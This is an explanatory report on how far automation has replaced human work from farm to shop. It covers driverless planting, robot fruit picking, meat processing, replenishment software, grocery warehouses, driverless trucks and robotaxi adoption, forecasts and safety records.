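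Mistakes are more serious in planting, where a fault that goes unnoticed for an hour leaves seven acres with a poor crop or none. Seeds have to go in at the right depth and spacing, and the farmer can't see a mistake once soil covers them. A driverless planter therefore needs sensors that measure what happens in each row and a connection that sends the readings to someone who can act on them.

### A crop planted with nobody in the cab

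Quint Pottinger farms about 2,000 acres near New Haven, Kentucky. After three years of drought, he sold two large tractors and two 40-foot planters and replaced them with one small tractor, a 20-foot planter and a Sabanto self-driving kit. In autumn 2025 the tractor pulled a 15-foot seed drill and sowed 500 acres of wheat, rye and barley with nobody in the cab. In spring 2026 it planted the corn and soybeans with the 20-foot planter.

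*Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes a day that begins at about 5:30 with a text message to wake the tractor's computer. By six, Pottinger has looked through the cameras and started the tractor, which plants until around midnight. When the tractor finishes a field, its software sends views from its four cameras and waits for approval before the tractor crosses to the next, according to KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*. The correction signal arrives over the cellular network, with Starlink's satellite internet as a backup.

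People still visit the tractor several times a day. Whoever passes the planter on the way to work in the morning refills the seed and fuel. Pottinger checks it at noon, the last person to leave checks it in the evening, and Pottinger checks it again by phone before going to bed. Precision Farming Dealer reports that Pottinger at first felt the need to check every five minutes, while Sabanto recommends checking every four hours.

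The small tractor is also slow. It planted at about 3 miles an hour instead of 5, which gave better seed depth in ground covered with thick rye. Normally that speed would be uneconomical, because large, fast machines cover the most acres for each hour a driver is paid. Without a driver, a cheap machine can make up for its low speed by working 16 or 20 hours a day.

The speed gains are smaller than some accounts suggest. Pottinger's 840 acres of corn took ten and a half days to plant, or 80 acres a day. The two big planters used to cover the whole farm in about 23 days, or 87 acres a day. One small tractor did nearly as much work a day as two large ones and freed their drivers, but it did not plant faster.

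Pottinger also had to change the farm to suit the tractor. The tractor is not allowed to drive itself on public roads, so Pottinger gave up some rented fields and kept adjoining ones, leaving three blocks of land. Miller (2026) reports in *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* that someone now has to move the tractor by road only three or four times. Robotaxi companies similarly choose which streets to serve. At harvest, a person still drove the combine.

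Morgan calls Pottinger the first farmer in the United States to plant a whole crop this way. Precision Farming Dealer, citing the state's agriculture department, reports that Pottinger was the first in Kentucky, joining fewer than 50 farms nationwide. Morgan may be counting only farmers who, like Pottinger, paid full price and ran the tractor without a company or research project in charge.

On either account, the practice is extremely rare. Fifty farms are less than 0.003% of the country's 1.9 million. If each had planted 2,000 acres, they would have covered 100,000 acres, or about 0.06% of the roughly 180 million that Americans plant with corn and soybeans. Sabanto, one of the better-known suppliers, had 200 to 300 kits at work in the United States, Canada and Australia in spring 2026, and some of those were mowing turf.

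Suppliers are making it easier to follow Pottinger's example. In July 2026 a sprayer that aims at individual plants began working behind Sabanto's driverless tractors, according to Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (2026). High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026) reports that in November Sabanto added support for the brand of planter monitor that Pottinger uses. The next buyer should therefore have less work to do to make the equipment function together.

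Price, patchy mobile coverage and farmers' doubts still hold back driverless tractors. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) covers a study by Hexagon, which supplies positioning equipment. Even Hexagon expects that, at first, a person will drive the tractor to the field and then leave it to work alone.

### Why fruit picking lags

A combine harvester can cut every plant in a wheat field because all the grain ripens together and broken straw doesn't matter. Machines also shake almonds off the tree, beat wine grapes from the vine and pull up whole tomato plants for canning. Bruising the grapes and tomatoes doesn't matter much because they will be crushed within hours.

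A robot picking fresh strawberries, apples or peaches has to make a choice about each fruit. It has to find the fruit behind leaves, judge whether it is ripe, reach it without breaking the branch, detach it without bruising it and set it down gently. It has to do this thousands of times a day, in changing light, on plants of different shapes. Better image recognition has made finding the fruit and judging ripeness much easier, but reaching and gripping have improved more slowly.

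Whether a fruit-picking robot is profitable depends on its speed. If a worker picks an apple every second and a half and a robot arm needs six seconds, the machine needs four arms to keep up with one person. The harvest may last only a few weeks, and the machine then sits idle until the next year. Abundant Robotics, a Californian company whose robots picked apples with a vacuum tube, closed in 2021 after failing to build a business around them.

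Some growers have changed the plants instead, training apple trees flat against wires so that the fruit hangs in the open. A few companies now pick strawberries and greenhouse tomatoes with small fleets of robots. In other orchards and vineyards, people pick the fruit and driverless carts carry the full trays away. The main results of the dealer surveys exclude fruit and vegetable growers. There is no reliable figure for the share of fresh fruit that robots pick, but it is certainly small.

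### Indoor farms

Vertical farms grow lettuce and herbs on stacked shelves under electric light. They avoid most of the problems machines have outdoors, because the floor is flat, the light is constant and the plants reach the machine in identical trays. Software controls temperature, water and nutrients, and machines sow the seed, move the trays and cut the leaves. By these measures, the best-funded vertical farms were among the most automated farms in the world.

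Several of them failed anyway. AeroFarms, based in New Jersey at the time, filed for bankruptcy in June 2023 and came out of it three months later. Bowery Farming, which investors had valued at $2.3 billion in 2021, shut down in November 2024. Plenty, a California company, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and came out of it that spring with a plan to grow strawberries instead of lettuce, in Virginia.

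The machines could do the work, but the companies had to pay for buildings, lights and electricity to grow a cheap crop that fields grow with free sunlight. When interest rates rose after 2021, investors became less willing to cover the losses. Most lettuce still grows outdoors, where crews cut much of it by hand.

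## How automated is the route from farm to shop?

Software often decides how much food a large supermarket orders, but people still drive nearly all the trucks that deliver it and fill nearly all the shelves. Warehouses are more automated than trucking and shelf-filling but less automated than ordering. In food plants the order was reversed, with machines doing much of the heavy, repetitive work long before software made any of the decisions.

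The table follows a chicken from an American farm to a supermarket.

| Step | Who or what does the work | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the birds | Mostly crews, by hand | The processor, which sets the date |
| Killing and plucking | Machines | Staff, who choose the settings |
| Removing the organs | Machines in large plants, with people to correct mistakes | Inspectors and staff, who reject bad carcasses |
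| Cutting meat off the bone | People and machines | The worker, or a fixed machine setting |
| Portioning and weighing | Machines | Software, for each piece |
| Cold storage | Mostly forklift drivers | Software, which assigns each pallet a place |
| Ordering for the store | Software | Software, unless a manager overrides it |
| Assembling the store's delivery | People or machines | Software, which lists what to send |
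| Driving to the store | Nearly always people | Dispatchers, with route-planning software |
| Filling the shelf | People | Store staff, following a plan from head office |

### Inside the plant

Plucking is the easiest step to automate. Hot water loosens the feathers, and rotating rubber fingers pull them out, bending to fit birds of different sizes. *A review of robotic and automated systems in meat processing* (2025) describes plucking as already automated.

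Removing the organs is harder, because a tool that goes slightly too deep can tear the gut and spill its contents onto the meat. The same review says that plants often do this by hand, although automated systems can now outperform manual labor. The organs also lie in a slightly different place in each carcass, so a machine can't make the same cut every time. *Real-Time Working-Point Detection and Estimation for an Evisceration Robot* (2026) tries to solve this by using a depth camera to find the right spot before the robot moves. Chickens are easier than larger animals because a plant receives thousands of young birds of similar size every hour. *Robot Technology for Pork and Beef Meat Slaughtering Process* (2023) found that automation of this step had advanced mainly for poultry.

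Engineers have been working on a robot that can cut through a chicken's shoulder joint since at least 2007, and researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 (*Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting*). Many plants use deboning machines, but workers leave less meat on the bone because they can feel where it is and adjust the knife. Most meat-cutting machines do only one job, according to *Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm* (2024), so a small plant that sells many cuts would need several machines.

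Once the meat is off the bone, machines can take over both deciding how to cut it and cutting it. A scanner measures each breast fillet, software calculates which cuts will give portions of the right weight with the least waste, and a blade or water jet makes the cuts. Optical grading of fruit is similar. Rollers turn each apple under cameras, software grades it by size, color and bruising, and the line drops it into the matching lane. Workers remove the bad fruit that the cameras miss.

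Milk plants have automated a simpler decision for decades. If milk leaving the heater is below the legal pasteurizing temperature, usually about 72°C, a valve sends it back to be heated again.

Large plants commonly use such equipment, but there are few reliable counts of how many do. There are also few reliable counts of automated cold stores, where cranes carry pallets up racks that can be more than 30 metres high, often at −20°C or below. A tall building takes less energy per pallet to cool, and few people have to work in the cold. But it is expensive to build and difficult to adapt, so most cold stores still employ forklift drivers. Even there, drivers usually follow software instructions on where to put each pallet.

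### How software orders the chicken

Suppose a supermarket receives chicken on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings. After the store closes on Monday, the software works out Wednesday's delivery.

1. It forecasts demand from past checkout sales, adjusting for the day of the week, the season and any price promotion. It expects the store to sell 40 packs on Tuesday, 42 on Wednesday and 48 on Thursday, or 130 before Friday's delivery arrives.
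2. It adds safety stock in case the forecast is too low. The forecast for a single day is typically off by about 10 packs (the standard deviation of its errors). Errors on different days partly cancel out, so the typical error over three days is 10 × √3, or about 17 packs. To avoid running out in 95% of such periods, the store needs about 1.65 times that, or 29 extra packs.
3. It subtracts the stock the store already has. The target is 130 + 29 = 159 packs, and the records show 57 in the store, so it needs 102. Chicken comes in cases of 12, so the software rounds up and orders nine cases, or 108 packs.
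4. It sends the order to the retailer's distribution center. Software there adds up the orders from all its stores, compares the total with its own stock and sends a purchase order to the chicken processor.

A manager may override the order because of something missing from the data, such as a street festival on Thursday or a broken refrigerator. The stock record may also be wrong. If staff threw away 12 spoiled packs without recording it, the store has 45 packs rather than 57 and needs ten cases. Some systems, such as Peak's commercial *Replenishment Agent*, place store orders by themselves and refer only exceptions to staff.

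Field studies disagree on whether overrides help. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) examined 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets in one chain. Managers often moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The results suggest this improved on the ordering software, which ignored the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

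Managers performed worse in two later experiments. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. At a car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones, probably because software has little sales history for a new product, which makes a merchant's knowledge more useful. Car parts don't spoil within days, so the 5.77% figure may not apply to fresh food such as chicken. Still, the results support letting managers override the software when they have information it lacks, rather than whenever they disagree with its recommendations.

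Retailers automated ordering long before they automated most of the physical work. Supermarkets began scanning barcodes at the checkout in 1974, which gave them a record of every sale. By the late 1980s, Procter & Gamble was using Walmart's data to restock its diapers without waiting for Walmart to place an order. At that time, people still moved nearly every case in a grocery warehouse. Calculating an order takes only data and a computer, but moving the goods takes expensive machinery at every site. Food distribution therefore came to depend on software early, and a cyberattack on an ordering system can now hold up deliveries even if every truck still works.

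### Grocery warehouses

At Walmart, the largest American grocer, about 60% of US stores were receiving some freight from automated distribution centers in early 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Walmart e-commerce sales top $150B for first time*. In many of these centers, machines unpack incoming pallets, small robots store the cases on racks, and robot arms stack a new pallet for each store.

A store counts toward the 60% even if most of its goods come from elsewhere, so the figure isn't the share of freight that machines handle. Walmart was also still converting its warehouses. Quartz's *Walmart's AI and automation push* reports that 23 of the company's 42 regional distribution centers were at some stage of conversion. Those centers mainly handle goods that don't need refrigeration, so our chicken would usually go through a separate network for fresh and frozen food. In 2024, Walmart announced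 five automated centers for that network.

Walmart (2026) says that about half the volume in its US online fulfillment centers is automated, but its stores fulfill more than 80% of its US online orders, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time*. If the fulfillment centers handle the rest, the automated part covers less than about a tenth of all online orders. In the stores, employees mostly pick items from the aisles by hand. Garland (2026) reports in *Walmart equipping a store with Symbotic fulfillment system* that Walmart is equipping one store with an automated picking system, which should start working in early 2027.

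The British company Ocado automates more of the picking. In its warehouses, robots run along the top of a large grid, lift out crates of groceries stacked below, and carry them to workers, who take out the items each customer ordered. Ocado has since added robot arms that pick items directly. Ocado's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) lists 23 warehouses worldwide, 14 of which have the arms. In mid-2025, people still picked most of the groceries at Luton, north of London, one of the company's most advanced sites. The arms picked about 40% of the volume there, according to Ocado's *Half Year Results 2025* (2025).

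### Why Kroger closed robot warehouses

Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, began working with Ocado in 2018 to build warehouses for online orders. In November 2025 it said it would close three of them, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, in January 2026. Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses* reports that Kroger then had eight. Kroger (2025) expected a charge of about $2.6 billion, which it attributed to the closures and to the automated network "not meeting financial expectations". It also expected its new plan to raise the online business's earnings by about $400 million in 2026.

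Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told the trade news site Grocery Dive that the warehouses were in the wrong places, and Kroger did not blame the robots for failing to do the work. The warehouses stood outside cities, where too few people ordered and drivers had to go a long way to reach them. A robot warehouse costs almost as much to own half empty as full, so each order had to cover a larger share of the cost. American customers also wanted faster delivery than a distant warehouse could offer, and some competitors promised it within 30 minutes.

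Kroger had doubts well before the closures. It paused the project in September 2023 to see whether the first sites would meet their targets, then spent more on Ocado's equipment in 2024. Kroger agreed to pay Ocado $350 million over the closures, mainly to replace future fees for the warehouses' capacity. Ocado said the closures would cut its fees by about $50 million in the 2026 financial year, so the payment equalled about seven years of lost fees at that rate.

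Much of the work went back to people, as Kroger turned to its more than 2,700 supermarkets and to delivery companies such as Instacart, whose workers collect groceries from store shelves. The robot warehouses had also employed many people. Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B* cites a report of more than 1,000 layoffs. Meanwhile, Kroger said in October 2026 that it would cut 3,000 corporate jobs over three years as it expands its use of AI, according to KIRO 7's *Kroger to lay off 3,000 corporate employees over 3 years* (2026).

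Like Kroger, the Canadian chain Sobeys withdrew. It closed its Ocado warehouse in Calgary and paid a termination fee, as interactive investor's *Why Ocado shares just crashed to 13-year low* reports. Kroger has kept its other five sites, but its planned warehouse in Phoenix is two years late, according to Quilter Cheviot's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026).

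Other retailers are still buying warehouse automation. In October 2026 Walmart committed about $6 billion to more automation from its supplier Symbotic, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement* (2026). Walmart already has a steady flow of goods to thousands of stores, so it doesn't have to wait for online customers to fill its warehouses. In July Ocado (2026) announced a warehouse for a European retailer, which will move its existing online orders there and expects to use just over half the capacity from the start. That should reduce the risk of repeating Kroger's problem.

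### Driverless food trucks

Gatik, an American company, runs driverless trucks between distribution centers and stores. These trips suit automation because the trucks repeat the same few routes, which the company can choose and test in advance. Its trucks are also smaller than Aurora's long-haul trucks.

Gatik started with one route of about two miles, between a warehouse and a store in Bentonville, Arkansas. Walmart (2020) announced that a Gatik truck would begin carrying groceries there with nobody on board in 2021. Gatik's routes now extend up to 400 miles, according to *Gatik raises $200M to scale driverless freight to thousands* (Wasson, 2026).

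Gatik's customers include Walmart, Kroger and the meat producer Tyson, and it operates around Dallas–Fort Worth, Phoenix and northwest Arkansas, according to Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Trucking Firm Gatik Inks Contracts Worth $600 Million* (2026). Its trucks can carry chilled and frozen food, so they already transport some American chicken. In June 2026 PepsiCo announced a multi-year agreement covering about 250 retail locations in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas. The trucks carry snacks and drinks between bottling plants, storage sites and stores, according to TechSpot's *PepsiCo deploys fleet of driverless trucks to deliver Doritos and drinks* (2026).

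The fleet is still tiny. Gatik had more than 40 trucks running with nobody on board in June, according to TechNews' *PepsiCo 和 Gatik 宣布北美部署自動駕駛區域物流系統* (2026), while Walmart alone employs more than 10,000 truck drivers. In January, Gatik planned to have 60 within weeks and hundreds by the end of the year.

Gatik's count of driverless orders makes its operation look larger than its mileage does. By January 2026 it had completed 60,000 driverless orders but driven only a little over 10,000 driverless miles on public roads, according to FreightWaves' *Gatik launches fully driverless commercial trucking operations*. That is about six orders per mile, so an order can't be a separate trip. One truck may carry dozens of households' online orders. The total reached 85,000 in August, a rise of only 25,000 in seven months, even though Gatik had at least four times as many driverless trucks as in January.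 It may have moved from household orders to larger loads for stores, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

In Canada, Gatik has put safety drivers back in its trucks. Gatik's *Autonomous freight, at scale* dates the company's first deliveries without a safety driver for the grocer Loblaw, in Brampton, Ontario, to October 2022. In January 2026, its Loblaw trucks in Ontario had safety drivers again. The two companies had agreed to expand the fleet to 50 trucks by the end of 2026, serving more than 300 stores around Toronto. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that these trucks would start with safety drivers and go driverless later.

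## How fast did the handover go, compared with what was forecast?

Tractors took about half a century to reach half of American farms, while automatic steering spread to half of the country's corn land in less than 20 years. Robotaxis have carried the public for six years but drive far less than 1% of American miles. Carmakers and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised large driverless fleets by about 2020, but none delivered one on time.

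### From first sale to half the market

| Machine | First sale | Share of what | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 1902 | US farms | 25 (1927) | 49 (1951) |
| Tractor | 1902 | US farm horsepower | About 18 (1920) | 32 (1934) |
| Milking robot | 1992 | Dutch dairy farms | About 18 (2010) | Not reached by the early 2020s |
| Automatic steering | Late 1990s | US corn acres | About 5 (early 2000s) | Under 20 (by 2016) |
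| Robotaxi | 2020 | US road miles | Not reached | Not reached |

The first commercial gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The later tractor dates are estimates that assume steady growth between the census figures in Olmstead and Rhode (2001), *Reshaping the Landscape*. The share of farms with a tractor was 3.6% in 1920, 13.5% in 1930, 23.1% in 1940 and 46.9% in 1950. Tractors' share of horsepower rose much sooner because large farms bought them first.

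In 1940, about four fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules, typically using the tractor for plowing and the animals for other jobs.

By USDA's count, farmers used automatic steering on 5.3% of corn acres in 2001 and 58% in 2016. The early figures overstate how much machines steered, because USDA also counted light bars, which only guide the driver. By 2019 the survey had dropped light bars, and farmers still used automatic steering on well over half of cotton and sorghum acres.

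Milking robots spread much faster in some countries than in others. They accounted for more than half of Norway's milk within about 30 years of the first commercial units, while most large American dairy farms still had none in 2023.

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Its reported weekly rides grew quickly from a very low base:

| Date | Rides a week | Doubling time since the previous figure |
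|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 months |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | Unknown |

Quartz reported the 100,000 figure, and Oh reported the March 2026 figure in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in November the company was still saying only that it provided more than half a million rides a week. The number may have risen in those eight months, but Waymo had not announced a new milestone.

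Going from 0.006% of miles driven in America to 10% would take nearly 11 more doublings. That is about ten years at one doubling every 11 months, or a little over five at one every six months. Neither is a safe forecast, since the doubling time has been getting longer.

How fast robotaxis spread depends heavily on which market is measured. By late 2024, Waymo had about a fifth of ride-hailing within its San Francisco service area, according to estimates from customers' receipts. This was little more than a year after the state let it charge for driverless rides across the city. In that small market, robotaxis passed 10% faster than anything in the table above. Across California, they made up only a fraction of taxi trips in September 2025, although their passenger miles had grown about tenfold since mid-2024, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

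New technologies usually spread slowly. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a study of 265 innovations, which usually took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market. Hybrid corn took only 4 to 12 years, while steam locomotives took 54. Tractors took about 33 years to go from 10% to 90% of farm horsepower. Driverless cars would have had to spread unusually fast to meet a forecast that they would replace most driving within a decade of their first sale.

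### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Tesla will drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017 (Musk) | 2016 | Missed |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 (Musk) | 2019 | Missed. Tesla's Austin service opened in 2025 |
| A large fleet of cars with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 (Ford) | 2016 | Missed. Ford shut down its self-driving partner in 2022 |
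| Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 (General Motors) | 2017 | Three years late. GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Up to 20,000 Jaguars giving a million rides a day by about 2022 (Waymo) | 2018 | Missed. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in autumn 2026 |
| Ten times as many weekly rides by summer 2024 (Waymo) | 2023 | Met in August 2024 |
| One million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo) | 2025 | About half that in November 2026 |
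| Driverless equipment for every step of growing corn and soybeans by 2030 (Deere) | 2022 | Not yet due |

The carmakers and Musk were forecasting when a technology that did not yet work would start working. They could already show cars driving well on chosen routes, but that was little evidence of how often a car would meet something unfamiliar in a million miles. They also had reasons to sound confident to investors and customers. Waymo's 2023 forecast was easier because the company already had a working service and needed to add cars and territory.

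Waymo already had a working service, but it was not certain to reach its target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told people to expect the company to meet the target, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*, and Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026. That was 60% more than ten months earlier, but reaching the target required 150% growth in the next eleven months.

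Waymo will almost certainly miss it. FutureSearch's AI-generated forecast from late November is that Alphabet will report about 650,000 weekly rides early in 2027, with only a 10% chance of more than 880,000.

Predictions about truck drivers' jobs have also been wrong so far. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warned that driverless trucks could cut demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.9 million in 2016 to about 2.2 million in 2024. For the prediction to come true, Aurora and Gatik would have to expand from tens of driverless trucks to hundreds of thousands in the next four years.

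Deere's goal for 2030 is harder to judge. The company was selling driverless tillage equipment soon after it announced the goal, and a few farmers now plant without anyone in the cab. But even Quint Pottinger's farm in Kentucky still needed someone to drive the combine at harvest. Deere could offer all the equipment by 2030 and still find few buyers for the complete set.

Sceptics made mistakes too. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would carry people between places of their choice in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

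### Why some machines spread faster

The obvious explanation is that a mistake on the road can do more harm to other people. A driverless tractor that makes a mistake in an empty field usually damages only some seed or a fence, while a robotaxi can kill a pedestrian. Developers therefore need much stronger evidence of safety before they take the driver out of a car. This helps explain why driverless trucks were working in mines years before they appeared on highways.

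Waymo has more than ten times as many cars as Sabanto has driverless tractor kits at work, even though a private field makes the engineering easier. Easier engineering doesn't make the machine profitable. A robotaxi can earn fares for most of the day all year round, but a tractor may plant for only a few weeks.

Automatic steering spread quickly partly because farmers could add it to tractors they already owned, while installing milking robots often meant rebuilding the barn. But Sabanto's driverless kit also fits existing tractors, and few farmers have bought one.

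The bigger difference between the two kits is that the driverless one has to work better before it is useful. Automatic steering saved fuel and reduced fatigue from the start, because the operator in the cab could correct its errors. A driverless kit saves hardly any wages until it can work for hours alone. The early tractor, like automatic steering, was useful despite its limits. It could not weed between rows of growing corn, but White notes that plowing took about 60% of the power needed in a year to grow wheat. A farmer could buy a tractor for plowing, sell one or two horses and keep the rest.

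Milking robots are an exception, since they had to do the whole job before anyone could leave the barn during milking. They spread anyway, at least in northern Europe. A robot that fails to attach a teat cup can try again, and a farmer who lives next to the barn can deal with the occasional cow it cannot milk.

Long-lasting equipment also slows a changeover, even when everyone agrees the new version is better. Rubber tires for tractors arrived in 1932. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them, but in 1945 only about 72% of all wheeled tractors in use did. Olmstead and Rhode argue that economists should treat the move from horses to tractors the same way, as the gradual replacement of animals farmers already owned.

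Service life explains little about how fast robotaxis spread, because passengers can order a ride without waiting for their own cars to wear out. It didn't hold back automatic steering much either, since farmers could add it to old tractors.

Economists disagree about how much wages affected the spread of tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land, and have no difficulty borrowing or learning. Given actual prices, wages and improvements in tractor quality, the model closely reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor use. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, barely rose between 1910 and 1930, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labor than tractors, so rising wages made them too expensive to use.

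Wages alone do not easily explain the spread of tractors in the Corn Belt in the 1930s. Real farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, but the share of Corn Belt farmers with tractors rose from 25% to 40% during the Depression. Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, argues that, judging by the savings, nearly twice as many farmers there should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did. Clarke attributes the shortfall to financial barriers, which two New Deal agencies then helped to lower.

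The tractors had also changed. General-purpose models that could cultivate growing corn went from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940, and the Corn Belt adopted tractors fastest in those years. The Wheat Belt, where farmers had less need to weed between rows, had adopted them earlier. Cheap credit and a machine that suited corn probably both contributed, but their effects are hard to separate because they arrived together.

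Labor shortages today have not been enough to automate farm work, either. Fruit growers have struggled for years to find pickers, yet people still pick most fresh fruit by hand.

Regulatory approval matters most to companies whose machines already work. In January 2026, Waymo asked California to approve its plans for new territory and a new vehicle. The state utilities commission approved them six and a half months later, on August 14, according to its decision letter (CPUC, 2026). Farmers did not need such approval to buy automatic steering.

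This explanation does not fully fit Texas or California. Texas legalized driverless vehicles on its roads in 2017, but Aurora's trucks did not haul freight there without a driver until 2025. California has stricter rules than Texas, yet about 70% of Waymo's rides take place there.

### The slowdown in California

In the last quarter of 2025, ride requests in California grew by 40%, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, or about 3.7 million. Three quarters later it gave 4.08 million rides, only about 10% more. Weekly rides had risen to a peak in April 2026, fallen in the summer and then recovered:

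| Period in 2026 | Rides a week in California |
|---|---|
| April | 330,400 |
| June | About 315,000 |
| July and August | About 288,000 |
| September | About 357,000 |

The first possible explanation is the freeway pause. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction, according to a recall report from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began restoring it at the end of July. Many longer trips take much longer without freeways, so some passengers would have chosen another way to travel.

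To test this explanation, Hubbard predicted before the third-quarter data came out that rides would recover and trips would become longer. Both happened, and the average trip grew from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third. But the third-quarter average was also longer than the 4.0 miles recorded in May, even though freeways were available for only part of the quarter, so airport trips or a larger service area may have contributed. The pause also cannot explain why growth was already slowing in the first three months of the year.

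A second explanation is the wait for state approval. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that the delay was keeping Waymo out of parts of the state and preventing it from charging for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai. Approval came two weeks after freeway service began to return, so the September rebound fits this explanation too. However, being unable to expand would explain stalled growth more easily than a loss of rides in places Waymo already served.

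Demand may also have been running out in those places. The fleet kept growing while rides fell, so a shortage of cars probably did not cause the drop. Rides set a new record in September, so demand had not reached a fixed ceiling in April, but the gain since then was small.

The season may partly explain the weak ridership. Ridership was also weak in summer 2025, but protests in Los Angeles had reduced it, and two unusual summers cannot establish a seasonal pattern. The weak months in 2025 also make year-on-year growth look better than it was, so Hubbard considers September's 50% increase a fairer measure than the 53% for the whole quarter.

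The freeway pause is the best explanation for the summer fall, while the approval delay and weaker demand may explain more of the slowdown that began earlier. The fourth-quarter figures will be another test of the freeway explanation, because Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides again in November after California's motor vehicle department banned them in the state. If the explanation is right, trips should become shorter again and rides should fall. Storms that interrupted Bay Area service later in November will make the result harder to interpret.

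## Are the machines safer than the people they replace?

Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and an independent study supports this. They have not yet driven far enough to prove that they are involved in fewer deaths. Tesla and the Chinese operators publish too little data for a similar comparison. On farms, driverless tractors remove the risk of a driver being crushed, but there are no reliable accident figures for these machines. Milking robots have a mixed record on cow health.

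### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer) and 82% fewer with any injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same miles. It counts crashes in which its car made contact with something, regardless of fault, and grades each by the worst injury to anyone involved.

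| Area | Rider-only miles | Serious crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 |
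| All | 271.3 million | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 |

Waymo had no serious crashes in the smaller cities, but that is weak evidence of safety by itself. In Atlanta, for example, human drivers would have had only about two over the same mileage.

The biggest difference was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes improved least, with 88 compared with 169, probably because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyzed federal crash reports from all the robotaxi operators for 2021 to 2024. It found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into other vehicles.

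### How the human benchmark works

The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, then make three adjustments.

The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them. It also adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police by dividing the police count by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious crashes have no such correction.

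The third adjustment weights the human crash rate by where Waymo drives. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average for the county is three. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five. Waymo's researchers do this calculation with small squares on a map. They can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

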